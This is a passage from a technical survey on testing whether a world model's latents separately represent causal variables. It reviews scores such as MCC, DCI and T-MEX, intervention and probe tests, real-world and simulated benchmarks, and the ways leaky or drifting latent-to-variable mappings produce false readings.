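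Joshi and colleagues tested the scores on latents they computed from known variables by formula, instead of training encoders. Any failure was therefore due to the score, but the experiments can't show how often trained encoders cause such failures. The experiments also left out discrete variables, such as the state of a switch.

Random latents can get a high MCC when there are too few images. If m latents are unrelated to a variable, the largest of their correlations with it over n images is typically about √(2 ln m ÷ n), and MCC selects for large correlations. In the simulations, random latents scored about 0.3 with ten images per latent and 0.83 with two. Joshi and colleagues therefore distrust MCC with fewer than ten images per latent. This rule is crude, because the formula gives 0.21 for ten latents and 100 images but only 0.07 for 192 latents and 1,920 images, although both have ten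 images per latent. It is safer to follow their other advice and compute MCC for the same number of random latents on the same number of images. The R² of a probe on held-out images stayed near zero for random latents in all the simulations.

MCC, D and C can also fail to show that variables are missing from the latents. When there are fewer latents than variables, MCC averages only over the pairs it can match, so an encoder that kept one variable out of ten perfectly still scored 1. D and C can approach 1 here too, unless the importances for each variable are rescaled to sum to 1, as Eastwood and colleagues do. The probe's R² falls to about 0.1 in this example, which is a good reason to report it alongside the other scores.

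Extra latents can raise D and lower MCC. For linearly mixed latents, D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per variable to 0.80 with ten. A model with 192 latents for ten variables has about 19 per variable, so its D could be high even if its latents mix variables. MCC can be too low when one variable is split across several latents. If one latent stores the sine of the knife's angle and another the cosine, neither is perfectly correlated with the angle. MCC was about 0.85 for latents like these, even though none of them mixed two variables.

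DCI scores also depend on the choice of probe. Locatello and colleagues fitted boosted decision trees to 10,000 examples, while the GlanceNets paper used a linear regressor. If one variable is an exact function of another, trees can predict either variable from either latent, so D falls below 1 even when the latents are perfect. A linear probe may not have this problem.

### Latents as measuring instruments

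Yao and colleagues treat each latent as an instrument that measures causal variables. A measurement model lists the variables each latent is supposed to depend on. If it lists only one variable for a latent, the latent measures that variable exclusively.

Whether the measurements are good enough depends on the question. Yao and colleagues call a measurement model causally valid for a given calculation if replacing the true variables with the latents leaves the answer unchanged. The engineer can't work out how far a push moves the cup on average from a latent that holds the cup's position on an unknown curved scale, because the average depends on the scale. But if she only needs to adjust for the knife's starting position, a suitable method of adjustment can use any invertible transformation of it. If she adjusts for several variables together, the latents may even mix those variables.

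To check a measurement model, Yao and colleagues ask whether a latent still depends on one variable once all the others are known. For latent j and variable i, the hypothesis to test is

zⱼ is independent of Sᵢ, given all the other variables

If the latent z₁ depends only on the cup's position c, then z₁ is independent of the knife's position k given c, however correlated the two positions are. If z₁ = c + 0.5k, this independence fails. The T-MEX score counts the pairs of latent and causal variable for which the test result disagrees with the measurement model, so 0 is best.

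The test used a simulation with three hidden variables and latents that were supposed to measure only the first. The scores are averages over 50 data sets.

| Latent | T-MEX | R², first variable | R², second | R², third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Poorly trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Well trained, then mixed with the other two variables | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

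The deliberately mixed latent has lower R² for the second and third variables than the well-trained one, so it would seem better disentangled if judged by the off-diagonal entries alone. T-MEX ranks the latents correctly. It also tracked the error in a causal effect that Yao and colleagues estimated from each latent. A test on videos of ants gave a similar result.

T-MEX counts dependences without measuring their size, so a tiny trace of the knife's position in the cup's latent counts as much as an even mixture if there is enough data to detect it. With ten latents and ten variables, 90 of the 100 tests should find no dependence, so at the usual 5% error rate a perfect model would still get up to 4.5 disagreements on average by chance. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend correcting for the number of tests. The score also requires measurements of all the variables, and a strong correlation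 between variables leaves little independent variation to test. At a correlation of 0.99, only 2% of the variance in the knife's position remains once the cup's position is known.

### Changing one latent and watching the result

All of these scores describe unaltered images. To learn what a latent does inside the model, the engineer has to change it. She encodes a scene, changes one latent, and decodes the result or rolls the model forward. Raising the mixed z₁ by 1 while leaving z₂ alone gives a scene in which the cup has moved 1.33 to the right and the knife 0.67 to the left. The mixing is obvious here, even though these latents had an MCC of 0.98 on the correlated data.

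Some other variables should change too, as with the switch and the lamp earlier, so the best comparison is with the same change on the real table or in a simulator. She also has to read the cup's position from something other than the latent she changed, because otherwise the cup will appear to have moved regardless of what the model represents.

The researchers behind CITRIS avoided this circularity with a test on triplets of images:

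1. Pick two test images at random.
2. Render a third image that takes some of its true variables from the first image and the rest from the second. For example, it might have the first image's lighting and the second's object.
3. Encode the first two images, combine their latents in the same way, and decode the result.
4. Use a separate network, trained on labelled images, to read the variables from the decoded image, and compare them with those of the third image.

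An error of 1 matches a random guess, and 0 is a perfect result. On the teapot scenes, the average error was 0.02 for the reading network itself, 0.04 for CITRIS and 0.15 for the iVAE with 32 latents. This iVAE placed the teapot almost as accurately as CITRIS, with errors of 0.03 to 0.04 for each coordinate, but its error for the colour of the spotlight was 0.58. The test checks the encoder and decoder together but not the transition model.

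Evidence from language models suggests that correlational scores can't replace interventions. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied features that sparse autoencoders extracted from two small language models. These autoencoders rewrite a model's internal state as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. The test sentences varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject. D, informativeness and explicitness were all high, so most features seemed to concern one concept. The researchers then set the feature most correlated with a concept to five times its usual maximum and measured the change in every concept.

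Their selectivity score divides the change in the intended concept by the sum of the changes in the others. Its averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, so the side effects together typically outweighed the intended effect, though no single side effect necessarily did. Mueller and colleagues also changed two features at once and found that the effects added up, with an R² of at least 0.98. Features can therefore act without interacting even when each one changes several concepts. High D did not guarantee selective control in these tests, although setting a feature so far above its normal range may exaggerate side effects, and a world model's latents may behave differently.

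### A minimal test protocol

An engineer with a trained world model and access to the robot or a simulator could test the named latents in five steps:

1. Collect test scenes in which the variables vary independently, for example by placing the objects at random, and keep them out of training. About 1,000 labelled images would be a reasonable start for ten variables. If some variables can't be separated, use conditional tests like those in T-MEX and say which pairs remain doubtful.
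2. Match latents to variables on half of these images and compute the R² matrix on the other half, along with the R² of a linear probe on all the latents. Publish the whole matrix, not only its averages, and the same scores for random latents.
3. Change each latent in turn, by amounts that occur in the recordings. Decode the scene or roll it forward, and compare the result with the same change in the real or simulated scene. For each change, record the effect on the named variable, the expected effects on others, and any unexpected ones.
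4. Repeat the first three steps for at least five training seeds and report the worst run as well as the average. Zheng and colleagues used between five and twenty. One good run proves little, since scores can depend heavily on the seed.
5. Compute the matrix again for latents that the model has predicted several steps ahead, using the true variables at those later steps.

The last step is needed because scores on encoded frames test only the encoder. Suppose the encoder separates the cup and the knife perfectly and neither object moves, but the transition model adds 5% of the knife's position to the cup's latent at every step. After one step, the cup's latent explains 0.25% of the variance in the knife's position, which is too little to notice. After ten steps, it is c + 0.5k, the mixed latent from the start of this section, and explains 20% of that variance. The matrix should therefore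 cover rollouts as long as the longest one anyone plans to read.

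## Tests on physical systems, with people, and on widely used world models

Nearly all the high scores so far come from simulators and rendered scenes, and the researchers who proposed a method often built the scenes used to test it. Physical systems add sensor noise and other effects that researchers didn't design, but they make methods harder to score, because someone has to know the true variables. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, address this problem with an optical experiment in which a computer sets the causes.

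### A light tunnel with five known causes

The experiment is a tunnel with a light source at one end and a camera that sees the light through two rotating polarising filters. The five causal variables are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the filters, θ₁ and θ₂. The filters scale the light that reaches the camera by a factor proportional to

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀

where β₀ accounts for the light that gets through even when the filters are crossed. Only the difference between the angles matters here, so angles of 0° and 60° dim the light exactly as much as 30° and 90°. The separate angles show up only in reflections off the filter frames, which form a halo at the edge of the image. The information is there, though. An ordinary network trained on labelled images recovered all five variables reliably.

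Gamella and colleagues tried three methods, chosen partly because their code was available. The first, a contrastive method by Buchholz and others, received 60,000 images from six conditions, one without interventions and one for interventions on each of the five variables. The second, CITRIS, received images and a record of which variable the computer had intervened on at each step. They ran both methods on the real images and again on images from a simulator given the same kinds of input.

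| Method | Score | Real images | Simulated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | MCC | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| CITRIS | R² with own variable | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CITRIS | Highest R² with another variable | 0.62 | 0.64 |

On the rendered teapot, CITRIS scored 0.98 and 0.01 on the last two measures. The test images of the tunnel used independently sampled variables, so correlation between them can't explain the 0.62. Some group of latents held a good deal of information about a variable it wasn't meant to represent.

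The third method compares different measurements of the same moment and keeps what they have in common. It recovered the three colours from the camera image and a set of light sensors. It should also have recovered each filter's angle from the image and a sensor that measures that angle almost perfectly, but it failed for both filters. The sensor encoder worked, but the image encoder missed the angles. A network with the same architecture could find them when trained with labels.

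Gamella and colleagues think noise made the contrastive method fail, since the main difference between the simulator and the tunnel is that the simulator has none. The real light source flickers 2,000 times a second, the camera adds its own noise, and the filters change the strength of both. The method has to detect interventions in the latents, which noise could easily obscure. Gradually adding noise to the simulator would test this explanation. Noise can't be the main problem for the other two methods, which did about as badly on simulated images. Gamella and colleagues searched widely over training settings and consulted the developers of two of the methods, but they can't rule out that a different architecture or more data would have helped. They also left out the triplet test that the CITRIS researchers had used to select models, because it requires the true variables, which an engineer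 with unlabelled data from a robot wouldn't have.

After discussions with Francesco Locatello, one of the developers of the third method, Gamella and colleagues corrected a statement about its score and clarified that different inputs do produce different images. They originally wrote in their abstract that all the methods fail to recover the causal factors. The corrected version says that the methods fail to consistently recover them, which is fairer to the method that found the colours.

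The tunnel experiment tested only the step from causes to images. A computer program set how the five inputs depended on one another, so the experiment can't show whether the methods' assumptions about causes hold in nature. The experiment did not include BISCUIT or any JEPA. *CIDER-FM* (2026) reuses the tunnel's data for a different problem, predicting how the red light affects a light sensor while both filter angles are hidden. Its model starts from measured quantities, so it does not have to find the variables in an image.

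### Simulations that favour no method

Failure in one tunnel could be specific to polarised light. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) provide a broader test in *CausalVerse*, with 24 simulated scenes of people indoors, physical processes, robots and traffic. They designed the scenes to look realistic, without fitting them to any method's assumptions. The table gives averages over three scenes of physical processes, with R² computed from groups of latents rather than single ones.

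| Method | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Three of the four unsupervised methods kept most of the information about the variables, but none came close to putting each variable in its own latent. This is a strict test for contrastive learning and multiview, which are guaranteed to recover only groups of variables. Sufficient change is guaranteed to recover single variables, but it needs 2n + 1 conditions to separate n changing variables, and these scenes had only four. Its MCC rose clearly when Chen and colleagues generated a scene with enough conditions. On images of people, its R² fell to −6.77 when they gave it the wrong condition labels, which is far worse than always guessing the average.

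Video was harder still. Across one scene of falling objects and one of a robot, five methods that use temporal information had MCCs of 0.17 to 0.25 and R² of 0.49 to 0.65. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) later tested other training objectives on CausalVerse and also found MCCs below R². Contrastive and prototype-based objectives had MCCs of 0.16 to 0.62 and R² of 0.80 to 0.94.

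Results are better when the experimenters can control each variable. Kulkarni, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *ROPES*, recover the joint angles of a robot arm from images by moving one joint at a time. For joint i they collect two sets of images in which its angle follows two different random distributions, qᵢ and q̄ᵢ, while the rules for the other joints stay the same. If q and q̄ are the resulting distributions of the whole state z, everything but one term cancels:

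log q(z) − log q̄(z) = log qᵢ(zᵢ) − log q̄ᵢ(zᵢ)

The difference therefore changes only with the angle of joint i. If the latents were two joint angles rotated by 30 degrees, the difference would change with both latents, at 0.87 and 0.50 times the original rate. A classifier that learns to tell the two sets of images apart estimates the difference, and training favours latents for which the difference depends on only one coordinate.

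Kulkarni and colleagues report a strong correlation between the recovered and true angles. A competing method that learns from measured angles needed a substantial number of these labels to do better. But the images came from a simulator with a fixed camera, background and lighting. A physical arm would be a good next test, and the results would be easy to score because most robot arms already have sensors that measure joint angles.

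*Unsupervised learning of physical concepts via causal representation learning* (Duffy, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2026) also uses several experimental conditions, on problems ranging from a damped spring to a quantum lattice model. Its MCCs run from 0.71 to 0.99, again on simulated or computed data. The highest scores are for systems with one causal variable and one latent, where there is nothing to mix. The two systems with two variables scored between 0.71 and 0.90. For the spring, adding noise to either latent raised the error in reconstructing its motion about 28-fold. Duffy and colleagues conclude, correctly, that the latents for stiffness and damping hold distinct information, but two latents that each mixed stiffness and damping could produce the same result.

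### Whether people can use the latents

All of these scores compare latents with recorded values. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) tests latents on people instead. Participants adjust a generative model's latents until its output matches a target, so their performance depends on whether they can work out what each latent does. The task detected differences in interpretability that the researchers had built into the models, and participants' performance agreed with several separate measures of their understanding. Methods that had improved disentanglement on synthetic data also made models easier to use on real data. The researchers believed theirs was the first study to show this.

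This is encouraging for the readability of separate latents, but it doesn't test whether people can read the causal state of a world model. The participants were reproducing a target and didn't have to consider actions or predict the future. They could also succeed partly by trial and error, moving a latent back and forth until the picture looked right. An engineer reading a robot's state starts with the numbers and has to decide what they imply, possibly without a picture to check against.

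Few world-model researchers have tested whether people can read a model's state. Gkountouras and colleagues wrote their model's state out in plain English, but gave it to Llama 3 for planning, not to people. In a simple direct test, one group would see the named latents and a planned push, and predict where the cup and the knife will end up. A second group would make the same predictions from the camera image alone. Some trials should use states in which the model is wrong, because a readable state ought to help people notice errors as well as follow correct predictions.

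### Accurate prediction without the expected state

Developers train most large world models to predict, not to separate variables, and then look for familiar quantities in the latents. In a typical example, probes recover positions almost perfectly from LeWorldModel's latents on Push-T, but this doesn't show that the model would rely on those positions in a new task.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests this for foundation models, large networks that people train once and then adapt to many tasks. The test, called an inductive bias probe, has four steps:

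1. Choose the world model that the network is supposed to have learned, such as Newton's mechanics.
2. Generate many small data sets that are consistent with it.
3. Adapt the network to each data set separately.
4. Compare how the adapted networks extrapolate with the functions that the chosen world model allows.

Suppose two recordings of the robot's table end in exactly the same state after different pushes. Any quantity that depends only on the state must have the same value at the end of both. If a network adapted on a few examples gives the two endings different values, it has learned something about the pushes that the state does not contain.

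Networks trained on planetary orbits predicted those orbits well, but they did not apply Newtonian mechanics when the researchers adapted them to new physics tasks. The networks may still contain information about forces, which a probe with enough labels might extract. But they do not readily generalise in terms of forces, so an engineer with only a few labels should not count on reading forces from them. The result also depends on which world model the researchers choose as the standard. A network that fails by that standard could still represent orbits using a different set of variables that predicts them equally well.

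### Causal-JEPA

Two world models from 2026 are meant to learn more causal structure than ordinary prediction provides. In *Causal-JEPA*, Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) start with a frozen encoder that divides each video frame into slots, groups of latents that are each supposed to hold one object. During training, they hide the history of some objects after the earliest frame, and the predictor has to fill it in from the other objects. If a gripper hits a cup, for example, the predictor can infer the cup's hidden movement from the gripper's.

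They tested the model on CLEVRER, a collection of simulated videos of colliding objects with questions about them. Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened if the scene had been different. Accuracy on these rose from 47.7% without hidden histories to 68.8% when training hid four of the seven slots. The best number of slots to hide depended on the encoder. With another encoder, hiding two slots raised accuracy from 41.1% to 60.2%, but hiding four lowered it to 34.1%.

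On Push-T, hiding objects raised the planning success rate from 76.0% to 88.7%. A larger model that divides images into patches instead of objects reached 91.3%, but it used 75,264 numbers per frame, compared with 768 for Causal-JEPA. Planning with Causal-JEPA was more than eight times as fast.

None of these tests measures one variable at a time. The counterfactual questions come closest, but a separate network answers them, trained on the model's predictions of how the original video continues, so the world model never has to simulate the altered scene. On Push-T, success means reaching the goal, which can also be done with a rotated latent state. Each slot contains 128 numbers, and the tests don't show which ones hold the block's position or angle.

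Nam and colleagues use "causal" to mean predictive dependencies that run forward in time and remain stable when objects are hidden. They do not claim to identify causal variables. Their analysis assumes that each slot corresponds to one object, and they leave tests against known causal graphs to future work.

Hiding an object's history also differs from intervening on the object, because it changes what the predictor sees but not what happens on the table. If a cup and a knife are carried on the same tray, the predictor can reconstruct the cup's movement from the knife's, although neither moves the other. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that hidden common causes can make such variables useful for prediction. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) similarly distinguishes dividing a state into objects from knowing how interventions change it. *Do-JEPA* (2026),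 which uses LeWorldModel as its backbone and re-implements Causal-JEPA for comparison, also does not attempt to recover causal variables or graphs from pixels.

### Abductive World Modeling

*Abductive World Modeling via Causal Representation Learning* (BAIZ Team, 2026) adds a structured state to V-JEPA 2, a JEPA trained on video. The frozen V-JEPA 2 predicts features of the future. Other networks then use the present and predicted features to build three kinds of state: entity states for the objects, dynamic states for how each object changes, and relation states for each pair of objects. Labels for objects, motion and contact guide their training, so people decide in advance what each kind of state is for.

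The BAIZ Team do test individual quantities. They trained probes on Physion++, a set of simulated videos about physical properties:

| State | Quantity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whether an object is present | AUROC 0.96 |
| Entity | Spatial extent | R² 0.53 |
| Dynamic | Speed | R² 0.72 |
| Dynamic | Signed velocity | R² 0.38 |
| Relation | Contact | AUROC 0.98 |
| Relation | Distance between objects | R² 0.58 |
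| Relation | Time to contact | R² 0.55 |

AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a positive example than to a negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Contact is easy to read from the states, but direction of movement is not. These probes test whether each kind of state contains the intended quantities, but not whether it contains anything else. The BAIZ Team partly addressed this by predicting contact from each kind of state separately, and relation states predicted it best. Some overlap is unavoidable because the networks compute relation states from the other two kinds.

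They also hid parts of the state. Hiding the object that mattered for a prediction reduced AUROC from 0.796 to 0.739, while hiding an irrelevant object reduced it only to 0.783. This is reasonable evidence that the entity states are selective, but the evidence for relations is much weaker. Hiding the pair of objects that touched reduced the AUROC for contact by 0.0145, and hiding an unrelated pair reduced it by 0.0115, about 80% as much.

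In both tests, the researchers removed an entire object or pair. They did not change one object's position while keeping its speed the same, then compare the prediction with a scene altered in the same way. The system's design would limit what such a test could show, because V-JEPA 2 makes its prediction before the other networks build the structured state. If an engineer changed the entity state for the cup, V-JEPA 2's forecast would stay the same, because the entity state describes the forecast and does not produce it.

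The BAIZ Team's headline results are gains in task accuracy, reported relative to V-JEPA 2's accuracy. The 68.0% improvement in recognising actions in kitchen videos is a rise from 25.7% to 43.1%, and the 16.8% improvement on CLEVRER questions is a rise from 42.2% to 49.3%. However, the added networks had labels for objects and their interactions, so the gains may come from this extra supervision as much as from the method of inferring causes from a predicted future.

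### When an ordinary probe is enough

Results from the light tunnel and CausalVerse are a good argument for giving up on separate latents. In both, networks trained on labels recovered the variables that unsupervised methods had failed to separate. An engineer who has labelled images and only wants to know where the cup is can train a probe on the full latent state, whether the position is in one latent or spread across 192. She can monitor a rollout the same way, as long as she also tests the probe on predicted latents.

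The argument is weaker if she wants to change the state and see what the model predicts. Take the two mixed latents from the last section, z₁ = c + 0.5k and z₂ = 0.5c + k. A perfect probe for the cup's position computes 1.33z₁ − 0.67z₂. The smallest change that raises its reading by 1 is to add 0.6 to z₁ and subtract 0.3 from z₂. The new latents represent a cup that has moved by 1, which matches the probe's reading, but they also represent a knife that has moved by 0.8 in the opposite direction.

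With a second probe, for the knife, she can work out that adding 1 to z₁ and 0.5 to z₂ moves only the cup. A full set of accurate linear probes can therefore replace separate latents when there are as many latents as variables. But in a model with 192 latents and ten labelled variables, many different edits produce the same ten readings. Some of these edits may change things that nobody labelled, or create a latent state that no image would produce.

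Even a correct edit may not change the prediction if the transition model gets its information about the cup from other latents. The engineer can check this with the real-scene comparison from the test protocol. She also needs that comparison when the latents are separate, but then she has one number to change for each variable and fewer ways to change the wrong thing.

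## How an imperfect mapping goes wrong and how to detect it

A mapping can be right on every labelled image and still give false readings once the robot is at work. If the engineer displays the named variables as short sentences beside the camera image, such as "The cup is 12 cm right of the middle" and "The lamp is on", a false sentence will look just like a true one. To find a fault, she has to know how it arises, because a check that exposes one kind of fault can miss another.

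### Information under the wrong name

Leakage is information about one variable in the latent or read-out named for another. Correlated variables share some information even when every reading is perfect, so Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, counts only the excess. A read-out Ĉᵢ for variable Cᵢ leaks information about Cⱼ if

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

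where I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another.

Marconato and colleagues define leakage through a test. Suppose two latents should hold only the cup's position and the lamp's state, and somebody places the knife at random, so that neither variable gives any clue to where it is. A predictor then tries to work out from the two latents whether the knife is on the left. Leakage is the improvement in its average log-likelihood:

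Λ = (best score with the latents) − (best score without them)

If the latents are disentangled, moving the knife does not affect them, so no predictor can do better than guessing and Λ is zero. A positive Λ therefore proves that the latents are not disentangled. But Λ can also be zero when the latents contain information about the knife. For example, a cup latent that also contains the knife's distance from the middle of the table gives no clue to which side the knife is on. Marconato and colleagues argue that a Λ of zero rules out such cases, but the inequality they use holds in the opposite direction. It is safer to test whether the latents predict the knife's full position.

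*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes the kind of image classifier used in most experiments on leakage. One network predicts named concepts from an image, and another predicts the final answer from those concepts alone, much as a planner might work from a mapping's read-outs. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues trained such models to grade arthritis in X-rays from a single concept. When they trained both networks together, the error was between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept. A predictor given the concept's true value had errors of 0.59 to 0.80. Since the jointly trained read-out was more useful than the true value, it must have contained information besides the concept.

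Training the two networks separately brought the errors close to those of the predictor with true values. This is reassuring for the causal mapper of Gkountouras and colleagues, which is separate from the planner. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage even with separate training. Their concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and they removed every 4 and 5 from a dataset of handwritten digits. Both concepts were then false for every remaining digit, so their true values could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. A second network still distinguished them with 69% accuracy using only the two concept scores, where guessing gives 50%.

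The scores were continuous, so they reflected how far each image was from looking like a 4 or a 5. That distance contains a lot of information about the image's general appearance. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction in which the images varied most, and this direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

When only the knife on the robot's table moves, the cup's reading might also shift by a centimetre. The engineer would probably not notice, but a planner that receives the exact reading would use the shift. If the planner does worse when she replaces its readings with true values, she can suspect leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses this comparison and also shuffles the concepts, which should reduce a classifier's accuracy to chance if it relies on their meaning.

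An easy repair is to pass on only coarse readings. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information about the answer that continuous scores contain beyond their yes-or-no versions, and rounding the scores to yes or no removes exactly this part. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can reveal a lot about an image, so rounding does not remove all leakage. It also discards precision that a robot may need. The better repair is to separate the latents so that the cup's latent contains nothing about the knife.

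### A door reading taken from the light

Suppose a room has a door and a light. In the labelled images, the door is open half the time, the light is on half the time, and the two have a correlation of 0.95. For balanced yes-or-no variables, the share of images in which they agree is

(1 + 0.95) ÷ 2 = 97.5%

A mapping that uses the light's state to report whether the door is open is therefore 97.5% accurate. If people later open the door and switch the light independently, its accuracy falls to 50%. The engineer would see a previously reliable door reading start to fail and change whenever somebody used the light switch.

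Collecting more labels of the same kind won't reveal that the mapping tracks the light instead of the door, but checking the images where the two disagree will. Among 1,000 labelled images, about 25 show an open door with the light off or a closed door with the light on. The mapping gets all 25 wrong, while one that tracks the door gets nearly all of them right. One repair is to refit the mapping with each of these images counted 39 times, so that the 25 weigh as much as the other 975. But 25 images are few, and a hundred new ones with the door and the light set independently would be better. If the latents themselves merge the door with the light, neither remedy is enough, and the world model must also be retrained on new recordings.

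Fokkema and colleagues give the example of a model that learns the concept "cow" from pictures taken in Switzerland and comes to associate it with mountains. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) found that concept accuracy rose when an image's number and colour agreed more often, since a model could then predict the number from the colour. In the language-model experiments of Mueller and colleagues, probe scores held steady until the correlation between two concepts passed 0.5, and then fell. The door and the light have a correlation of 0.95, far above that level.

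Another way to check a reading is to cover part of the image and measure how much the concept predictions change. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) did this with photographs of birds and everyday scenes in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, measuring the average change on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Images | Covering the named part or object | Covering an unrelated one |
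|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |

Which part of the bird the researchers covered hardly affected the model's predictions. In one example, the model predicted the same tail colour when the tail was hidden, because it could infer the colour from the head and body. This is not always a fault in a world model, which should remember or infer where a hidden object is. But the engineer should know whether the robot's prediction about the door is based on the door itself or inferred from the light.

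The problem can also arise without correlated concepts. Raman and colleagues also trained models on simple shapes that varied independently. The deepest models predicted every concept perfectly, yet changes elsewhere in the image could completely reverse their predictions. Small programs found these changes by searching for the worst possible case, so they are unlikely to occur by accident. For ordinary images, training on more combinations of concepts made the predictions more stable, which is another reason to vary the robot's scenes.

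### Merged, split and missing variables

A merged latent holds one number for two variables, such as the position of a tray that always carried both the cup and the knife. The mapping computes both positions from that latent, so the displayed distance between them never changes. The engineer can detect this by moving only the knife and checking whether both readings change, or neither does. Refitting the mapping can't recover the distance, so she has to record the two objects moving separately and retrain the model, or rename the latent "tray position" and make no claim about the objects on it.

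The mapping is easier to repair when a variable is split across latents, such as when the knife's angle is stored as a sine and a cosine. A mapping that uses only the sine can't distinguish 30 degrees from 150 degrees, so the display will sometimes show the blade pointing the wrong way. A scatter plot of true against predicted angles will then show two branches instead of one line. Fitting the mapping on both latents fixes this, and Fokkema and colleagues extend their estimator to groups of latents for such cases.

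If a variable is missing from the latents, the mapping still produces a value, usually the average or an estimate based on something correlated. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) reports an example, using a decoder trained on LeWAM's frozen latents to view its imagined rollouts. On Push-T, the block was always in the right place but its rotation was blurry, and irrelevant objects had almost completely disappeared. In a cube-lifting task, the irrelevant blocks were either absent or in the wrong place. The researchers think the misplaced blocks came from the decoder rather than the latents, so a convincing image of an object does not prove that the latents contain it.

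An average score over all variables can hide one that is missing from the latents, so each variable needs its own score. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) trains a separate probe for every quantity and compares its error with that of a control trained on shuffled targets. If the two errors are about equal, the latents don't help predict that quantity. The paper also reports positions and velocities separately.

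A less obvious problem is that latents can encode variables that barely changed during training. Marconato and colleagues demonstrated this with GlanceNets, classifiers that combine disentangled latents with a test for unfamiliar images. They trained several models to recognise the shape, size and rotation of a small figure that stayed almost exactly in the middle of the picture, then moved the figure and tested whether the latents revealed its position. A concept bottleneck model's latents did so with about 90% accuracy, and those of a GlanceNet without its test for unfamiliar images with about 99%, compared with 50% for guessing. Although the latents were well named and fully supervised, training had not taught the encoder to keep position out of them.

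The camera above the robot's table is a variable of this kind. If somebody knocks it, every reading on the display may change even though no object has moved. The engineer can prevent this by shifting the camera slightly between recordings. The engineer can also list everything that stayed fixed, such as the tablecloth and the time of day, and change each in a few test images.

### Readings that fail during a rollout

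The engineer fits the mapping on latents that the encoder produced from real images. In a rollout, she applies it to latents that the transition model produced, which may be unlike any the encoder would give. Suppose latents 1 and 3 both equal the cup's position on every encoded frame. These two mappings then fit the labelled images equally well:

cup = z₁

cup = 3z₁ − 2z₃

If latent 3 drifts by 1 cm during a rollout while latent 1 stays correct, the upper formula still gives the right position, but the lower one is off by 2 cm. She can't tell from labelled images alone which formula is safer.

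Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models*, measured this effect using a chaotic wave equation. They trained their standard model's decoder only on encoded states and one-step predictions. The model's rollouts stayed accurate for an average of 3.87 time units before the error exceeded half the system's normal variation. When they also trained the model to decode its own rollouts correctly, the average rose to 6.97 units without adding parameters.

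The new training changed the transition model as well as the decoder, and better decoding accounts for only part of the gain. Shah and Shrestha compared the decoders on predicted latents at the same distance from the encoding of the true state, 0.3 of the typical distance between unrelated states. The standard decoder's error was 0.38, and the error of the decoder trained on rollouts was 0.28. Widening the latent state from 16 to 48 latents shortened the standard model's accurate period from 3.00 units to 2.27. One likely reason is that a rollout in a wider state can drift in more directions that the decoder's training did not cover. The experiments cover only this system, but a robot's model with 192 latents has many such directions.

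*Mind the Gap* (2026) uses a check on LeWorldModel that can help locate the fault: it decodes both the latent of a real future frame and the model's prediction of that latent, then compares each result with the true image. The engineer can run the same check on her mapping with recorded sequences, and also measure how far the predicted latent is from the nearest encoded latents.

| Reading from the real later frame | Reading from the predicted latent | Distance from encoded latents | Likely fault |
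|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right or wrong | Any | The mapping or the encoder |
| Right | Wrong | Small | The model predicted a different scene |
| Right | Wrong | Large | The mapping is outside the range it was fitted on |

The remedy for the last row is to refit the mapping on a mixture of encoded and predicted latents, with the true values at the later steps as targets. However, when the model can't predict the cup's position many steps ahead, a mapping trained to minimise squared error will give something close to the average position, which makes the display look steadier than the model's predictions justify.

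### Coordinates that do not fit together

Sometimes each variable's reading is plausible but the combination is impossible. Suppose a kitchen robot is about to drop an egg that is equally likely to land on the counter, at 0 cm along the wall and a height of 90 cm, or in the sink, at 60 cm and a height of 70 cm. A model that predicts the two coordinates independently gets the probabilities for each coordinate right, but half of its samples are impossible outcomes. A quarter put the egg inside the counter, at 0 cm and a height of 70 cm, and another quarter leave it in the air above the sink, at 60 cm and a height of 90 cm. If the display shows averages, it puts the egg at 30 cm and a height of 80 cm, which matches neither possible outcome.

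Gkountouras and colleagues suspected this kind of mistake when their model did poorly at picking things up. Testing one coordinate at a time would not detect it. The engineer has to compare whole predicted positions with those in the labelled images and count the predictions that have no labelled position nearby.

A better mapping can't repair a transition model that has lost how the coordinates depend on each other. The model has to predict the coordinates together, for example by choosing between the counter and the sink before predicting the egg's exact position. The name "egg position" then applies to the whole block of latents, which Marconato and colleagues' definition of concept alignment allows.

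### Correct readings that the planner ignores

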